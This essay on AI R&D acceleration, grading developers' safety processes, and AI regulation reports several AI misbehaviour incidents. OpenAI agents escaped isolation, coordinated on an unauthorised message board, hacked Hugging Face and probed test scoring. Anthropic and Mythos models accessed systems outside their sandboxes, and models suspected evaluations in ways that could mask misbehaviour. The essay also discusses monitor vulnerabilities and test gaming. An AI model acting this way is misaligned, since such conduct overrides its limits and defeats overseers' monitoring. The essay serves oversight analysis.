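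METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If AI keeps speeding up the research that produces better AI, *d* will keep shrinking, and a developer that sets its schedule to suit this year's pace will need to change it again. However, Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturated, and METR is uncertain how well progress on clearly defined tasks carries over to broader abilities.

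The results for internal models make it much less plausible that the data reflect a single jump with no change in the underlying pace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could have explained the data that way. Even specialists had expected less acceleration; the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

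The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. This is a serious concern, because publishing a method for improving models quickly could widen the gap between capability and controls everywhere.

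The investigation also omits how Anthropic divides its computing between capabilities and safety, which matters more for comparing capability with controls. METR had planned to check this, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached any conclusion. The investigation therefore produced an estimate of how quickly the models are improving, but not of how much effort goes into keeping them safe.

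### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this kind of progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the change, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

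*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

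METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the larger investigation, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant to give early warning. In May, METR (2026) had already judged that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

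In early November, Anthropic said in the documents for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had. It explained in an amended filing that it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

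A grader could fairly count this towards Tier 4, because Anthropic acted on an expectation, as its policy allowed, without waiting for proof. The interval around the main estimate was 1.5 to 2.8, so proof might have taken a long time, and waiting for it would have defeated the purpose of an early warning.

The delay counts against Anthropic. If the models did cross the threshold by 15 July, it took nearly four months to recognise this. With a doubling time of six months, capability would grow by more than half in that time. The model above assumes that each review gets the right answer, so it has no term for slow recognition. If a developer needs an extra four months to recognise a change, those months have to be added to *T* + *L*.

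Declaring a threshold met commits the developer to whatever safeguards its policy requires at that threshold, but that doesn't lower risk either unless the safeguards work.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's July incident shows what can happen when a developer underestimates its model. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

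The technical failure of the isolation followed a governance failure, in which OpenAI underestimated the model and so did not run its new monitoring on it. Because the decision to monitor depended on an estimate of capability, one mistake in that estimate removed the safeguard that might have revealed the mistake. OpenAI would have avoided this with a rule that every internal model is monitored unless a named person approves an exception. An exception would also have given a grader a record of who decided that the model didn't need monitoring.

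Nobody in charge seems to have had a plan ready. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the break-in took officials by surprise, and that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Bot Mutiny describes a three-week exercise in which METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents, as it stood on or before 21 July. Switching on the monitoring earlier might therefore not have been enough. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

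The incident can be explained without fast progress. OpenAI set up a test badly, and companies made mistakes like that long before AI. Anthropic's incidents partly support this explanation. Its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four cases, all during tests in which an evaluation partner had mistakenly left an internet connection open. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security.

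But capability still matters, because an open connection is dangerous only if the model can do something harmful with it. A company can make the same configuration mistake every year without consequences until it has a model that can exploit it. Anthropic also reported two alignment problems in these incidents: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Better configuration alone would not fix either problem.

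Anthropic's experience also shows how long detection can take. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A fourth had happened in January, but staff came across it only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A grader would hope to see this second search from a Tier 3 or Tier 4 company. Even so, a serious incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, which is longer than capability takes to double at the faster pace in the model.

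### When a newer model behaves better

Behavior can change between models along with capability. Anthropic tested several models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*) that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, released in June.

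This is good evidence that safety doesn't always fall behind. In about five months, the rate of a worrying behaviour fell by a factor of more than 12. Even if each such act by the newer model could do twice as much damage, the expected damage in these scenarios would have fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level. Claude Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, scored 3.3%, so the improvement wasn't confined to one model. Developers can evidently change some behaviour in less than the six months the example allows for building a control.

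A Tier wouldn't show this improvement either. Anthropic's process was much the same in June as in November, so a grader would probably have given it the same Tier on both dates. Residual risk can fall as well as rise while the process stays the same.

Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

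Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 96% of scenarios. An overall rate of 3.1% would then mean that it misbehaves in

3.1% ÷ 4% ≈ 78%

of the scenarios in which it suspects nothing. That would be twice the rate for Mythos 5. The two percentages come from different tests, and Mythos 5.2 may behave just as well when it has no suspicion, so this is not an estimate of its real behaviour. It shows how little the 3.1% can rule out until someone measures the two kinds of scenario separately.

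Anthropic had already listed among the limitations of its August report that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". Tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary work would help, as would checking its behaviour in ordinary use. Both get harder as models improve, because a more capable model is probably better at noticing the signs of a test.

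## Grades used by law and investors, and what to publish beside them

NIST wrote the Tiers to help organisations plan their own work, and an organisation that overrates itself for that purpose misleads mostly its own staff. But if a grade affects licensing, lawsuits or share prices, a developer gains from looking rigorous whether or not it is.

### How rewards distort a grade

Suppose a high grade would bring a developer $20 million in contracts. It could rewrite its policies for $1 million, with a 60% chance of convincing a grader who reads only documents. Or it could test all its internal models properly for $15 million, with a 95% chance. The expected gains are

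rewriting: 60% × $20 million − $1 million = $11 million
testing: 95% × $20 million − $15 million = $4 million.

So the documents improve first. If the grader also reads test records, rewriting alone might work only 10% of the time, for a gain of $1 million. Testing is then the better choice, as it is whenever the chance of fooling the grader is below 25%.

But the grader has to get those records from the developer, which can restrict access next time or hire another grader. This dependence will soon matter more. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the auditor and billing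 the developer.

Rewards also favour vague promises, which are harder to break. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes an early case under SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had left out safeguards against deception and sabotage that its framework required at that level.

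OpenAI disputes this. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it needed the safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. It had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgement. Whichever side is right, a precise promise would not have given OpenAI this defence.

One argument for public grades is that they can push companies to improve. Stelling and colleagues argue that once one company makes a specific commitment, its rivals can no longer easily call the commitment impractical. They also cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

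There is little evidence from AI developers on either side. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, so public grading was evidently not enough to stop them. But the revisions that SaferAI studied lowered the companies' scores, whereas a company gaming that scorecard would want to raise its score.

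OpenAI did become keener on regulation in August 2026, when it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which explains it better than a grade does. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the change might also help OpenAI by hindering competitors.

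### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, the security of model weights and internal use. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

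SB 53 therefore legally requires the company to follow its written policy, which is part of the adapted Tier 3. It lets the company decide what the policy contains and sets no threshold or minimum safeguard. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, summarized the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. A California Assembly analysis from July 2025 describes annual outside audits of compliance starting in 2030, which the final law omits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) records that amendments in September cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The new maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered.

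The law comes closest to measuring results in its incident rules, which require developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. This mostly means a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and KQED reports that the Hugging Face break-in didn't qualify. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. A lawyer might argue that this exclusion doesn't apply to OpenAI's test, because it was designed to measure hacking, but would still have to show that the model deceived its developer and that this materially raised catastrophic risk.

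In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in anyway. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A developer's policies can thus be used as evidence against it, which gives its lawyers another reason to keep them vague.

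A Tier could gain legal force in California without any new law. The state already requires a developer's framework to describe how it incorporates national standards, so a company could promise in its framework to meet the adapted Tier 3. It would then risk a fine for falling short, which would probably deter most companies from making the promise.

### Europe and the federal proposals

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

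METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, shows what such a framework might contain. The imaginary developer sorts its models into risk tiers, which describe how dangerous a model is. It defines at least one tier that none of its models has reached and estimates when one will. That estimate resembles the forecast in the adapted Tier 4. The developer also fully reassesses its most capable model at least every six months, with some exceptions. METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe how to define the tiers or which safeguards to use for each.

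Hashim and colleagues describe three serious proposals in the US Congress as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- The FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, has no binding federal safety standards. It relies on independent organisations to check developers.
- The MONITOR Act also uses independent organisations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
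- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government standards before internal or external deployment. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one that directly addresses the gap between capability and controls. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, require a company to set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep to them. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and if capability doubles every six months, models would be eight times as capable by then.

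As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three grades a developer's process. The original FRONTIER Act did have tiers, but they depended on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

A grade might matter more under a general duty of care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a draft bill from September that would create such a duty and override state AI laws. A court would have to decide whether a developer had been careful enough, and a Tier would be an obvious thing for either side to cite.

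Companies can also try to influence the rules. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked the Senate to have the government set binding standards and to require independent audits.

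### Legal protection for following NIST

Two states already reward companies for following a NIST framework. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defence when someone sues it over a data breach and alleges inadequate security. To qualify, the business needs a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a framework the act recognises, such as the CSF. The act doesn't mention Tiers, and what counts as adequate depends on factors such as the business's size and the sensitivity of its data.

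The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, mainly bans certain deliberate uses of AI, such as building a system to encourage self-harm. It protects a company that finds its own violation through an internal review if the company also substantially complies with a recognised framework, such as NIST's generative AI profile, which supplements the AI Risk Management Framework. This rewards companies for looking for their own faults, which is a better incentive than rewarding them for documents alone.

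| Law or proposal | Process | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a framework, follow it and review it yearly | None required; some severe incidents must go to the state |
| EU Code of Practice | Supply a framework; assess models against risk tiers | Risk that the company has determined to be acceptable |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent evaluations | No binding standard; the government can block dangerous models |
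| MONITOR Act | Independent evaluations | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluations inside the company | Models meet government safety standards |
| Ohio | A security programme that fits a recognised framework | None |
| Texas | Internal review and a recognised framework | None |

Legal protection would be the worst use a legislature could make of Tiers, because a developer with excellent procedures and a dangerous model could escape liability for the harm, leaving the victims to pay. It would be safer to use Tiers to decide how often a regulator inspects. The regulator might inspect a Tier 2 developer every three months and a Tier 3 developer every six. An undeserved grade would then delay an inspection but would not protect the developer from liability.

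### Investors

Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its planned share sale that its acceleration threshold had been met, which shows how investors can draw out information. People who bought the shares can sue over a misleading statement in such a filing, so a company has to be more careful there than in a blog post.

Investors could use a Tier to estimate how likely a company is to face fines, lawsuits or a forced pause. But a strict rule about when to stop training, which protects the public, could also cost shareholders months of revenue. Some investors might therefore prefer a company with a good process and a weak stopping rule, and the adapted Tiers would give such a company a high grade.

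Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that listed American companies already have to disclose the risks they face. They want AI developers to disclose the risks their products pose to society as well. Listing can also change how a company governs itself. The New York Stock Exchange, for example, requires an internal audit function, which most published safety frameworks don't mention. The auditors would probably start with the accounts, but they could investigate how the company tests its models too.

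### Pairing a risk with a control

The missing half of a Tier grade is how much risk remains, and Campos and colleagues propose a way to track it. A developer first states its risk tolerance, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing $500 million in damage. It then chooses two kinds of measurement:

- A key risk indicator stands in for the danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test.
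- A key control indicator stands in for the strength of the safeguards, such as how often testers get past a filter.

The developer sets a rule in advance that if the risk indicator reaches a given level, the control indicator must reach a corresponding one. In a fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, requires security level 3 for its weights. If the developer can't reach the required control, it must pause development until it can, a stopping condition that the Tiers lack.

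The tolerance, the risk and the control depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third. If *R* is the tolerance and *p* is the yearly chance of disaster with no controls, the controls must remove at least

1 − *R* ÷ *p*

of the risk. The table uses a tolerance of 1% and invented values of *p* for models that can do progressively longer hacking tasks.

| Models that can do tasks of up to | Yearly chance with no controls | Share of the risk that controls must remove |
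|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 10% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 95% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 98% |

Blocking 98% of attacks instead of 95% cuts the number that get through by more than half, from five in 100 to two. Campos and colleagues observe that developers have few controls for the most serious risks, so in practice they can mainly vary how capable their models become.

One suggested way to get the numbers is to ask experts which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before a criminal group became, say, 10 percentage points more likely to get malware into a large company. A developer can do most of this before training starts. It can also predict which levels the new model will reach and have the controls ready.

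They think regulators should set the tolerance, as the aviation authorities do, because it concerns how much risk society will accept. There is also an arithmetical reason. If ten developers each choose a tolerance of 1% a year and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a disaster in a given year is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

A company that sets its own tolerance has little reason to leave room for the other nine.

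### Safety cases and security levels

A developer may also need to explain why its measurements add up to safety. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument that safety cases for frontier AI typically use. For a model that might launch cyberattacks of its own accord, they would run roughly as follows:

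1. Inability: the model can't carry out a serious attack. The evidence is that it fails hard hacking tests even when experts help it do its best.
2. Control: the model could carry out an attack, but the safeguards would stop it. The evidence is that testers who tell it to attack can't get it past the monitoring.
3. Alignment: the model is unlikely to try. The evidence would be about how it behaves when it has the chance and thinks nobody is watching.

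The argument that a model is unable to cause harm is the easiest to support, but it is also the first to fail as models improve. METR's October review of Anthropic relied largely on an argument of this kind. Alignment is much harder to show. As of early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no method that could give a high degree of assurance that a large language model is aligned. Alignment also wouldn't help if a customer asked an obedient model to write malware.

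A reader can challenge the weakest step in a safety case, which is hard to do with a grade. But the developer usually writes the safety case and chooses the evidence, so an outsider should try to refute it before anyone relies on it.

A scale that grades results already exists for protecting model weights from theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organisation, defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer at each level could probably stop.

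| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by states with leading cyber forces |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

A Tier 4 developer could be at SL2 if it is improving fast from a low base. METR's example framework requires a company to reach SL3 before developing a model that can solve half of the hacking challenges that take an expert eight hours. Before releasing the model, the company must also check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities.

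Security levels also need a date. A criminal group with a strong model may be able to do what only a state could do a year earlier, so a developer can drop from SL3 to SL2 without changing anything.

### A sample report card

A grader could put these measurements beside the Tier. The card below covers cyberattacks by customers and the theft of weights at two invented developers on 1 December 2026. It uses the 1% tolerance and the levels of control from the earlier table, and the assumption that stopping 98% of test attacks removes 98% of the risk.

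| Entry | Developer C | Developer D |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | 3 in both columns | 2 in both columns |
| Evidence depth | AAL-2 audit, assuming a complete list of models | AAL-1 audit |
| Capability level | 4-hour hacking tasks; possibly 6 | 20-minute hacking tasks; possibly 30 |
| Control strength: misuse | None of 150 test attacks succeeded | None of 30 test attacks succeeded |
| Control strength: theft | SL3 | SL1 |
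| Controls sufficient up to | 8-hour tasks | 2-hour tasks |
| Margin | 1.3 | 4 |
| Expiry date | Mid-February 2027 | 1 December 2027 |

The number of test attacks limits what the grader can claim. If none of 150 attacks succeeds, the grader can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 2%, which meets the requirement for 8-hour tasks. If none of 30 succeeds, the upper bound is about 10%, which is only low enough for 2-hour tasks.

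The margin is the capability that the controls can handle divided by the highest plausible capability of the current model. For Developer C it is 8 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.3. If capability doubles every six months, the margin lasts

6 × log₂(8 ÷ 6) ≈ 2.5 months,

so the card expires in mid-February. A grader who used the central estimate of four hours would have let it run until June. If capability doubled every four months, it would expire around 20 January. The card should also lapse early if the developer starts using a much stronger model, suffers a serious incident or learns of a new way around its filters.

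C has the higher Tier, but D has the larger margin and is safer from misuse for now because its models can't do much. However, a Tier 2 company may not test a model that only its staff use, so D could use up its margin without noticing. C is more likely to notice. If C's next controls take four months to build, they will be ready about six weeks after the current ones stop being sufficient, so C should plan to hold back any stronger model until they are ready.

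### Uncertain estimates, gamed tests and secret evidence

The figures on such a card could be badly wrong and give a false impression of precision. Campos and colleagues concede that linking a test score to a yearly chance of damage remains difficult. If the true chance of damage without controls is ten times the estimate, the developer can let through only a tenth as many attacks as the estimate implied.

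This is a good reason to publish ranges and to take the expiry date from the cautious end, but a weaker reason to publish nothing, because a developer that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk. If it publishes that level as a number, other people can argue that it is too high.

Developers can game tests too. A developer wants a low score for dangerous abilities, so it may not try hard to draw out everything its model can do. Campos and colleagues would require it to try as hard as a real attacker would, and to let outsiders vet the tests and run their own. The developer wants a high score for its safeguards, and could train its filter on the attacks it expects testers to use. Testers should therefore keep some of their methods secret and change them each time.

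Even an honest test can mislead if real attackers have more patience. Suppose each test attack lasts a day and succeeds 2% of the time. If each day's attempt is independent, an attacker who keeps trying for 35 days has about an even chance of getting through:

1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51.

The developer needs to ban such people long before then, so the card should also include how quickly it detects repeated attempts.

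Some of the evidence has to stay private. A list of successful attacks would help attackers, and evidence about faster training could help other developers advance faster. SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. Companies must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. For a report card, the auditor could similarly publish the margin and share the details of the attacks only with the regulator.

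Even the margin may be sensitive, because a margin below 1 would show criminals which model to try. The auditor could report such a margin to the regulator at once and give the developer a short, fixed time to strengthen its controls or withdraw the model before the public sees it. If the deadline could be extended indefinitely, the developer would have little reason to hurry.
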